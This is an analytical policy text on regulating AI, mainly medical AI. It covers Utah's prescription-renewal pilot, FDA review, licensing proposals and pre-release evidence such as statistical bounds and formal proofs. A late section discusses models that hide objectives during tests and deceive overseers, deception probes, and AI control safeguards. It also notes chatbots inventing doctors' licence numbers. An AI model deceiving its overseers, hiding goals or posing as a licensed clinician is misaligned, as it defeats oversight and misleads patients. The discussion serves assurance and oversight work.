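These are good reasons to use compute and revenue to decide which developers get a closer look. A developer above the threshold could have to tell the regulator about a planned run, keep records and let testers in. If the model turns out to be harmless, the only loss is some paperwork and a few weeks of testers' time. The EU's is the best existing design for this purpose because it lets officials correct the number in both directions.

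Training compute is a poor basis for deciding how safe a system must be. Falling below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations shows only that a model took relatively little compute to train. Duties that arise from a particular use, such as testing an AI medication agent on kidney patients, should apply regardless of training compute. Nor should two large models face the same restrictions merely because both took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, if one has passed demanding tests and the other has failed them.

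Perplexity suits the same limited role. Kaplan accepts that a low loss roughly indicates the minimum a model will be able to do, but says it does not indicate the maximum. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason for a regulator to send in testers early, but a high loss does not justify keeping them away, because later training may have added a great deal of capability and the company may have gamed the figure.

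Crossing a threshold should be enough by itself to trigger a duty only where the harm would be severe and irreversible. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for these risks, with tests before release and a way to shut the system down. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, because no developer can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If a company cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it should not be allowed to publish the weights and assess the benefits afterwards. The threshold has to be defined by a specific ability, and someone other than the company should decide whether the tests have ruled that ability out.

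## Who should approve an AI system that does a doctor's work?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license the people who practise medicine. This division works well for a surgeon with a scalpel, because the FDA can regulate the scalpel and the state medical board can oversee the surgeon. It works badly for software that questions a patient, decides on a treatment and writes the prescription, because the software is both the device and the practitioner.

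### A device, a practitioner or neither

Under federal law, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, apart from some tools that only support clinicians. Under state law, diagnosing and prescribing are the practice of medicine, which requires a licence. A system that prescribes unaided should therefore need permission from both the FDA and a state medical board. It may get permission from neither, because its maker can tell the FDA that the system is practising medicine and tell the board that the company only sells software. Sherman (2026), who works for the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), warns in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* that a board has authority over the professional who uses a tool, but that its authority over the tool itself depends on the statute.

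Yang and colleagues, who proposed the six levels for medical robots in 2017, anticipated this problem and suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed it as a "surgeon". The FDA would check that the machine does what its maker claims, and doctors would decide which patients it may treat and how closely someone must supervise it. A human surgeon can change instruments and keep the same licence, but when a developer changes an autonomous system's software, both the instrument and the "surgeon" change, so both approvals come into doubt.

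### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah was the first state to let software help renew prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reports that the programme began in December 2025, shortly before the state announced it in January. A patient asks Doctronic, a company that markets its software as an AI doctor, to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The software asks about side effects and allergies, checks for interactions with other drugs and assesses whether the treatment still works. It can propose a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids. According to an opinion article in STAT News (2026), nearly 200 drugs are eligible, all for chronic conditions.

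The state plans to reduce doctors' review of prescription renewals in three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). In phase one, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample.

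The pilot runs under a 12-month contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah's legislature created the office in 2024, and it can waive state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing. Under the contract, Doctronic must report every month on complaints, harmful outcomes and how often doctors agreed with the software. Injured patients can still sue the company, and either the office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time. The contract also states that it is not an "endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's use of AI, and Doctronic remains responsible for obtaining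 any federal permission it needs.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which consists largely of doctors, learned of the agreement only after the system was running. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because somebody has to check whether the dose is still right and the drug still works, and that a patient who keeps refilling without that check may spend years on an outdated treatment.

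The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Its officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also said the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

The state is right that phase one adds little risk, as long as the doctors read what they approve. The more important dispute is over who decides when the doctors can do less checking. Doctronic proposed the benchmarks for each phase, and the state accepted its proposal after reviewers suggested changes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) notes that the state's website describes the reported incidents as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are based on case comparisons that Doctronic submitted.

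High agreement with doctors can also mislead. Suppose doctors would approve 95 of every 100 renewal requests and stop the other five. Software that approved all 100 would agree with them 95% of the time but miss every patient who needed a change. Before moving to phase two, the state should know how many of those five the software caught.

The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. Eric Bressman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's own definition of a device. He adds that a bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that the law does not clearly allow it now. As of April, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency. By July the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene,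 according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, so the pilot depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board still wanted the pilot halted in July. The 12-month contract expires around the turn of the year, so Utah will soon have to extend it, replace it or let the pilot end. According to Sherman, other states, including Delaware, Kansas and Texas, have passed laws for similar healthcare trials, and bills were pending in seven more as of June.

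### An insulin agent and a fake doctor

UpDoc, a California company, sought federal clearance for software that deals with a more dangerous drug, insulin. The software helps patients adjust their doses, and too much insulin can kill within hours. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) shows that the agency cleared the software on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application. The FDA found it equivalent to a product already on sale and listed it as a drug dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives its purpose as managing medication for adults with type 2 diabetes.

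UpDoc, which news reports call the first AI agent to get FDA clearance, probably has less freedom than that description suggests. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, infers from public documents that a language model talks to the patient and passes the facts to a protocol that a clinician has set up. If so, the model could not make up its own dosing rule, though it could still record a blood sugar reading wrongly.

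In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. Yet *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes UpDoc as the first cleared product in which patients deal directly with a large language model. UpDoc's design may explain the contradiction, if the agency counts only the dose calculator inside it. McGuireWoods also points out that state rules on practising medicine still apply after clearance, which is one reason to expect a clinician to stay involved.

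Doctronic's system does a job that sounds safer, but the FDA has not reviewed it, and in phase three the system would act without a clinician setting limits for each patient. The two products differ more in which authority each company approached than in how dangerous their drugs are.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, under the state's law on medical practice. The suit seeks to stop the company's chatbots from posing as doctors and other licensed clinicians. According to Sherman, the bots made up Pennsylvania licence numbers when testers asked for them. A state can bring such a case without measuring how good a bot's advice is, because the claim to hold a licence is false regardless. That argument is less useful against a product like Doctronic's, which must tell patients that they are dealing with AI.

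### What the FDA's discussion paper proposes

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the FDA would expect more evidence for devices that rank higher on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how much harm it could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in the most detail.

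The FDA's examples show how the scales combine. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, even if the device only gives information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. A developer cannot lower a device's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. A device for patients may also rank higher than the same device for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Combining the scales is better than using the autonomy levels, which do not account for harm.

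The "competency" approach is based on how doctors are assessed. The FDA reasons that nobody can test a chatbot on every possible conversation, just as no examiner tests a medical student on every possible patient. Developers would first put the device through ten kinds of standard test, which the FDA calls benchmarking.

| Area | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Spotting emergencies; staying within the permitted role, even under manipulation; admitting uncertainty |
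| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communicating with patients |
| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers when the wording changes; working equally well for different groups |
| Agentic conduct (agents only) | Planning within limits, noticing errors in its tools, and stopping for a human before irreversible actions |

Too much caution also counts as a fault, so a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department would do badly. The dose calculations include adjustments for kidney function, which the update in the hospital example got wrong.

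Developers would then confirm that the device works in clinical conditions. The FDA lists five methods, from least to most rigorous: running the device on past patients' data, running it on live cases with its output hidden from staff, having actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, and running a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. Not every device would need a prospective study. For the hospital's medication agent, a trial on live cases with hidden output looks like a sensible minimum, because it would show which doses the agent would change on those wards before it was allowed to change any. After release, the FDA might have developers repeat the benchmarks and have independent clinicians review samples of the device's work.

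The FDA's decision depends heavily on what it compares the device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options: a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". The median is an easier standard to meet, since about half of clinicians exceed it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes a third option, the care a patient would probably get without the device, which might be a late appointment with a specialist or no treatment. A system that does worse than an average doctor could still help someone who would otherwise wait months to see one, but it would be hard to justify using it in a well-staffed hospital. The FDA could reasonably approve such a system only for places with long waits.

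### Objections to the FDA's approach

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. This is partly in the FDA's favour, because familiar methods are easier to enforce, but it also means that comparing a device to a doctor may add less than it seems to. Covington finds that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each position on its risk scales requires, or how the scales relate to the three existing risk classes.

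Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, which also reports worries about confusion between regulators. The FDA can clearly test a product before sale, but it is less clear whether it can go on to judge the product's competence as a licensing board judges a doctor's, since Congress has left the practice of medicine to the states.

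Any formal rules may be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most companies with generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". They choose functions, such as administrative work, that do not make the product a device.

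Like Utah, the FDA is letting AI treat patients while gathering evidence. In its TEMPO trial, companies are exempt from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription?

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The commenters included the provider groups that want developers to answer for safety and performance. In MedTech Dive's report, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, which they do not always do, and hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

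Others want a doctor to answer for every decision. In *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, the advocacy group Public Citizen and ten other organisations ask that each prescription remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. They cite research showing that some AI companies use contracts to protect themselves, while injured patients struggle to get the records they need to prove what happened.

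The two demands could conflict. If a doctor's signature is always on the prescription, a developer can blame the doctor, who may have had 20 seconds to read it. Whoever had the power to prevent an error should be responsible for it. A doctor who had the time and information to review a case can fairly be held responsible for approving it. If the software acted alone, or if its makers designed a review that nobody could carry out properly, the developer should be responsible, along with any hospital that chose the workload. Assigning responsibility this way requires a record of the information the software received, what it recommended and what the doctor did. Public Citizen and its partners are right to ask medical boards to require one.

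### Two plans for licensing AI

Bressman and three co-authors proposed a licence for clinical AI in November 2025. According to Penn LDI, the research institute where Bressman is a fellow, an AI system would first pass national tests, like a doctor's board exams. It would then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a junior doctor does in a residency. The licence would specify what the AI may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could restrict the AI further or switch it off.

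The FDA could run the tests, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. A new federal board would ideally oversee the scheme, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for errors in higher-risk work, and the developer would be liable for errors in lower-risk work that the system does with more autonomy.

The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank that favours lighter regulation, has drafted a bill for state legislatures called *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill would license the company that runs the system as a new kind of healthcare provider. Licences would normally be provisional for two years. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent clinician in the same field.

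| | Utah pilot | FDA paper | Bressman's plan | Cicero bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets the system start | State AI office and licensing division | FDA | FDA or a new federal board, then each hospital | State licensing director |
| Main test | Agreement with doctors | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation | National exams and a supervised pilot | Benchmarks set against human clinicians |
| Supervised period | Phases one and two | Depends on the method chosen | An AI "residency" | Two years, or less if results are good |
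| Later checks | Monthly reports | Repeat benchmarks and sample reviews | Yearly benchmarks and clinical results | Yearly performance reports |
| Who can stop it | The AI office | FDA | Licensing boards; hospitals locally | State licensing director |

The Cicero Institute rightly argues that patients who cannot find a doctor are being harmed now, and that delaying a useful system prolongs the harm. But its bill heavily favours approval. If the director did not decide within 90 days, or 120 in some cases, a company that swore it met the requirements would automatically get a temporary licence. Any rule that materially restricted AI providers would need approval from two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six votes. The board's four clinicians and one public member could therefore not pass such a rule without support from at least one of the four other experts.

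The provisional period also has a large loophole. The director could restrict a new system to certain places or a set number of patients, but those limits would not apply to a consenting patient whose doctor attested to a severe condition or several chronic ones. An unproven system could therefore treat some of the sickest patients first. The bill also caps damages for pain and suffering during this period and stops other state boards from restricting the lawful use of a licensed system. That last provision appears to be a response to the dispute in Utah.

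The bill would let some services operate without relying on FDA clearance, on the theory that they are professional services and not devices. But a state cannot change what counts as a device under federal law, and the bill disclaims any conflict with federal law. A company licensed under the bill might still need the FDA's permission.

The medical boards have no common position yet. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* says the workgroup will draft recommendations or model guidelines, especially for AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. Sherman expects the workgroup's report in April 2027. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence. That would keep a person accountable, but it would not by itself settle what a company may do with software that needs no licence holder to run it.

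### What a licence would add

The most useful part of a licence is its scope of practice, a list of what the holder may do and for whom. FDA clearance also comes with a stated use, but the FDA can do little if a hospital goes beyond it. A licence would bind the user as well. The hospital's medication agent might be allowed to reduce doses for adults with normal kidney function, but need a pharmacist's agreement for any other change. Changing a setting to let the agent do more would then breach the licence, whereas at present the hospital might be free to do it.

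Supervised probation helps because it produces evidence from real patients before the supervision ends. Utah's phases already work this way, and they are the best feature of its pilot. Renewal would force a review even of systems that nobody had complained about. Under Bressman's plan, a board could also discipline a system by putting it on probation, requiring a fix or narrowing its scope. A regulator that can only leave a product alone or remove it may wait too long to act.

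### What does not carry over from doctors to software

Exams are weaker evidence of competence for software than for doctors. Sherman notes that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, reported a perfect score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A person with that score would very likely also notice a confused patient or a lab result that made no sense. Bressman warns that a model can excel at test questions and still make things up, flatter the user or vary unpredictably in real use. The residency in Bressman's plan would therefore have to count for more than the exam.

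A probation long enough for a junior doctor may be far too short for software that will treat a whole state, because every copy of the software makes the same mistakes. A thousand doctors would also make many mistakes, but different ones. Suppose a system for renewing prescriptions always gets one combination of drugs wrong, and the combination comes up in one request in 2,000. Doctors who review its first 500 renewals have about a 78% chance of never seeing the problem, since (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78. If the system then handles 200,000 renewals a year, about 100 patients will get the wrong prescription.

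Updates are a bigger difficulty for licensing, because a developer can replace a model overnight under the same name. A yearly renewal would be much too slow to catch that. The Cicero Institute's bill would make companies keep a record of every version for two years, so that an investigator can replay a patient's case. That would be an advantage over human doctors, whose reasoning nobody can rerun. But the bill exempts parts that the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. For many products, this would exclude the part most likely to have caused the error.

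Discipline also works differently for AI systems than for doctors. Losing a licence ends a doctor's career and deters other doctors. The threat of losing a licence doesn't deter software, so regulators have to penalise the company, which is a good reason to license the company along with a specific version of its product. Suspending a popular system would also cut off all its patients on the same day. The Cicero bill sensibly requires a plan for that, including the transfer of patient data within 72 hours.

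The split that Yang and colleagues suggested still looks like the best basis for approval, provided that both approvals cover a named version and the FDA's comes first. One national test of the design would spare developers 50 separate ones, and state boards with a real vote could set the system's scope and supervision. States could still run trials before the FDA has assessed the system, but until then a doctor should approve every decision. This would delay the benefits for patients who have no doctor, possibly by years if the FDA takes as long over generative AI as it did over earlier AI devices. Under these rules, Utah could continue phase one but would have to delay phases two and three.

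## What can testing and certification establish before release?

The FDA, a state medical board and a hospital buyer would all rely on evidence gathered before an AI system went into general use. Each kind of evidence supports a different claim. The table applies these kinds of evidence to the hospital's medication agent, using invented results.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
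|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The agent chose the right dose in 970 of 1,000 test cases | How it handles cases unlike those |
| Red-team test | Testers made it order a dangerous dose | If they fail to, whether somebody else could |
| Statistical bound | Serious errors are probably rarer than a stated rate | Other patients, other software versions |
| Formal proof | No order can exceed a set maximum | Whether a dose below the maximum suits the patient |
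| Safety case | Why the evidence as a whole makes the agent acceptably safe on these wards | Whatever the argument overlooks |
| Management-system certificate | The developer has procedures for controlling risk | Whether this product is safe |
| Product certificate | This version meets a stated requirement | Anything the requirement omits |
| Trial in real use | Patients had fewer dosing errors with the agent than without it | Results in other hospitals |

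### Benchmarks and red teams

Benchmarks and red-team tests are better at showing that a system can do something dangerous than at showing that it cannot. Their results also depend on details that should not matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A benchmark that asks each question once, in one format, could pass a model that would comply if a user reworded the request. Testers can reduce this problem by wording each request in many ways and reporting how often the model fails, but they then have to decide how many trials are enough.

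### Thirty thousand clean orders

Suppose the hospital will accept fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 orders. If the agent's true error rate is p and the orders are independent of one another, its chance of getting through n orders without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 orders with no serious error. An agent with a higher error rate than that would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. A clean record is less convincing if most similar products have turned out to be bad, so this result does not mean the hospital can be 95% sure that the agent meets the standard.

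One serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 47,000 orders. The hospital should set these rules in advance, because a tester who keeps extending the test until the figure looks acceptable will pass bad systems more often than the stated 5%.

By the same rule, 500 faultless AI prescription renewals in Utah would show only that fewer than about 1 in 170 were wrong.

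Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, traces the 3/n rule to statistical work from 1934 and 1983 and stresses that it depends on how the tester samples and on keeping the system fixed. Both conditions are easy to break. A developer might take 1,000 patient charts and reword each one 30 times. If the rewording makes little difference, the resulting 30,000 tests are worth closer to 1,000, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000. A sample of real orders can mislead too. If only 300 of the 30,000 orders were for dialysis patients, the bound for those patients is 1%, a hundred times the overall figure.

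The orders should therefore come from the wards where the agent will work, as they would in a live trial with the agent's output hidden. A pharmacist must also check each order carefully enough to notice a mistake. At two minutes an order, that takes 1,000 hours, and any error the pharmacist misses makes the agent look safer than it is.

### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that, by the same arithmetic, cars would need an almost impossible amount of test driving. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat that rate. The table gives the results at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if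 it is real.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no worse than that, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Robotaxi companies now have much larger fleets, which can cover the same distance in fewer years. But they drive most of those miles with paying passengers, after the release decision that the test was meant to inform.

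Soon after the report came out, Peter Bishop, a software safety engineer, proposed an easier measure in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016). He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people whoever is driving. By that measure, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be about enough. This is a sensible first test, but it assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. For example, a car that never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at night would do very well on it.

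A bound applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Miles in dry Arizona suburbs don't count towards a claim about snow in Boston. Software updates cause the same problem. If the RAND fleet got an update every month, it would have used about 150 versions by the end of its 12.5 years, and none of them would have driven close to 275 million miles. The old miles are still useful if engineers have good reasons to think that an update left the braking unchanged, but those reasons can't come from the 3/n rule.

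### A certificate with a stated failure rate

In the hospital example, nobody was clearly responsible for setting an acceptable error rate. Levy and Perl's certification scheme starts with a public authority setting the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the system must handle. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate in those conditions, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the limit. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in return for mobility. They say no major jurisdiction has yet made such a decision for high-risk AI.

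Suppose the camera system behind a car's automatic emergency braking had to meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this on the road would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars.

They hope to avoid that with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an image that the system classifies correctly, for example by adding glare or simulating a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If those scores form a bell curve, RoMA can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during the test. gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat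 the test after every update.

The approach has trouble with a limit as strict as one in a billion. At 99% confidence, gRoMA's formula gives a margin of √(ln 100 ÷ 2n) for n images. Reducing that margin to one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take roughly 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. The bell curve is another weakness, because rare failures lie at its far end, where a small error in its shape matters most. In one check on a language model, RoMA estimated a score of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate was close, but the difference is still more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

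The tools also overlook some errors, because they start from images the system got right and so would not count a pedestrian it missed in the original picture. Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and say that the scheme still needs a trial on a real system. The scheme looks more practical for modest limits, since a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2.3 million images, which a developer could manage.

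Levy and Perl say that the certified rate no longer applies once conditions are outside the tested range. They want the car to detect when that happens, for instance in extreme weather, and carry out a safe manoeuvre.

### Behavioural tests and hidden objectives

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can recognise a test might not. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model hiding an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. More tests of the same kind cannot tell the two apart. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has some ability or treats different groups fairly, but not as evidence that it has no hidden objectives or will not deceive the people overseeing it.

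Their claim about what governance "demands" has weaker support. They reviewed 21 laws and other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but checked only four against the original text. They also concede that a company may be able to comply by documenting its own assessment. The laws may therefore require less than the paper's title suggests. Even so, the public could mistake a company's paperwork for proof that its model is safe.

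Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from probes, which are simple classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if deception were as rare as 100 answers in a million, the probes would catch nearly all 100 and also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right.

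Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial that combines probes with two other methods. One switches off parts of the model to see which ones its safe behaviour depends on. The other compares the model before and after its safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work on secure computers, though they admit this is not yet practical for the largest models.

The best reply is that a regulator may not need to know whether a model has a hidden objective. "AI control" researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them, and testers can attack those safeguards directly. The hospital could enforce a dose limit outside the model, stop the agent from editing its own logs and require a pharmacist to confirm every increase. Seth and Sankarapu answer that these safeguards limit the risk only while they hold, and that the laws often require evidence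 about the model itself.

The reply is convincing for the medication agent because the hospital controls everything the agent can access. It is much weaker for a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the safeguards. Laws should therefore require evidence about the safeguards wherever a developer or operator can keep them in place, and should not treat a clean test record as proof of what the model would do without them.

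### Formal proofs for 123 software libraries

A formal proof can cover every case, including those that no tester would think of. Such proofs once took too much work for most software. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that they had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

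The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed software unusual inputs and see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and show that each will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing inputs one at a time could never establish this, because even a 100-byte file has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible contents.

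The guarantee is also narrow. It applies to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V chip. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, and it doesn't show that the library gives the right answer. A dose calculator that confused milligrams with micrograms could have a valid proof of this kind, as long as it never crashed.

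Other groups are working on more common hardware and more ambitious properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the software behind the Signal messaging app has several security properties, including one that keeps old messages secret if somebody later steals the keys. A computer checked the 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines describing the chip and the required properties, which people have to check themselves.

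AI is making proofs easier to construct, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a formal-methods company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty is now choosing what to prove. Aviation had the same problem long before AI. Levy and Perl cite the claim that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the industry's software standard. But the MCAS software brought down two 737 MAX aircraft without malfunctioning, because its design allowed it to act on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights.

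Exact proofs are possible only for small neural networks, with at most a few thousand neurons according to Levy and Perl, so nobody can prove that the medication agent's model will choose the right dose. The hospital could still ask for a proof about the ordinary software around the model, such as the dose limiter. If every order has to pass through a limiter proven correct, no order can exceed the maximum dose, whatever the model produces.

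### Building a safety case

A safety case, which the UN's driving rules require, brings these different kinds of evidence together. Lee and colleagues' paper on safety cases for AI describes three parts: a claim, which is either true or false; evidence, meaning facts that bear on the claim; and an argument for why those facts support it.

The main claim for the medication agent might be that it is acceptably safe for adjusting adults' doses on three named wards when a pharmacist confirms every increase. The table breaks this into smaller claims.

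| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 order in 10,000 contains a serious error | The test orders are a fair sample of orders on these wards | 30,000 orders checked by pharmacists, with no serious error | A model update or a new group of patients |
| No order exceeds the maximum dose | Every order passes through the limiter | A formal proof of the limiter and a test of its connections | A route around the limiter, or a wrong maximum in the drug database |
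| The pharmacist catches harmful increases | The pharmacist has enough time and information to judge each one | A trial with deliberate errors hidden among the orders | 300 changes to read before the morning round |

Reviewers should spend much of their time on the second column, because all the evidence in the third could be accurate and still fail to support the claims, for example if the 30,000 orders came from a different hospital. The last column lists the events that should prompt somebody to reopen the case after release.

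Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers build to a fixed specification. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer, so developers argue that the system is no worse than the existing method. That method may never have been assessed, as with many of the original 510(k) predicates.

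A safety case can also be written to fit the results. Setting the pass marks before seeing the results is one protection against this. Tan tried this in an AI-assisted analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked good. But Tan had specified in advance what evidence would show that the stress calculation was stable, and the analysis did not produce enough of it. The stress criteria were therefore not marked as passed and went to an engineer for judgement.

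Another risk is that the safety case becomes outdated when the system changes. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) address this in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, using the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot must slow down when radiation passes one threshold and stop at a higher one. Their software rebuilds the relevant part of the safety case when the results of a formal check change, though this is automatic for only one of the two checking methods they use. They also mark assumptions that somebody must watch while the robot is running, because a proof that the robot stops at a certain reading is of little use if its radiation sensor has failed.

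### Certificates for companies and certificates for products

A hospital choosing between AI suppliers may see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. To get one, a company must satisfy a certifier that it manages its AI suitably, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. The certificate covers the organisation, so a claim about the doses an AI system recommends would need a separate product certificate. Audits of a company's quality system can miss faults in its products, as they did when the breast implant maker PIP used industrial silicone.

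*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten standards, laws and other schemes for overseeing AI. It finds that they are strong on processes and risk management but that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. An AI product could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the main US risk framework without doing any measurable good. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, favours independent certification and so has an interest in finding such a gap. Still, the finding about ISO/IEC 42001 is unsurprising, because it was designed as a management standard.

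Management certificates have one advantage for AI, because they cover a company's procedures for testing updates and investigating complaints, which should outlast any single version of a system. A product certificate covers a particular version, which the developer may replace within weeks, so a hospital has good reason to want both kinds.

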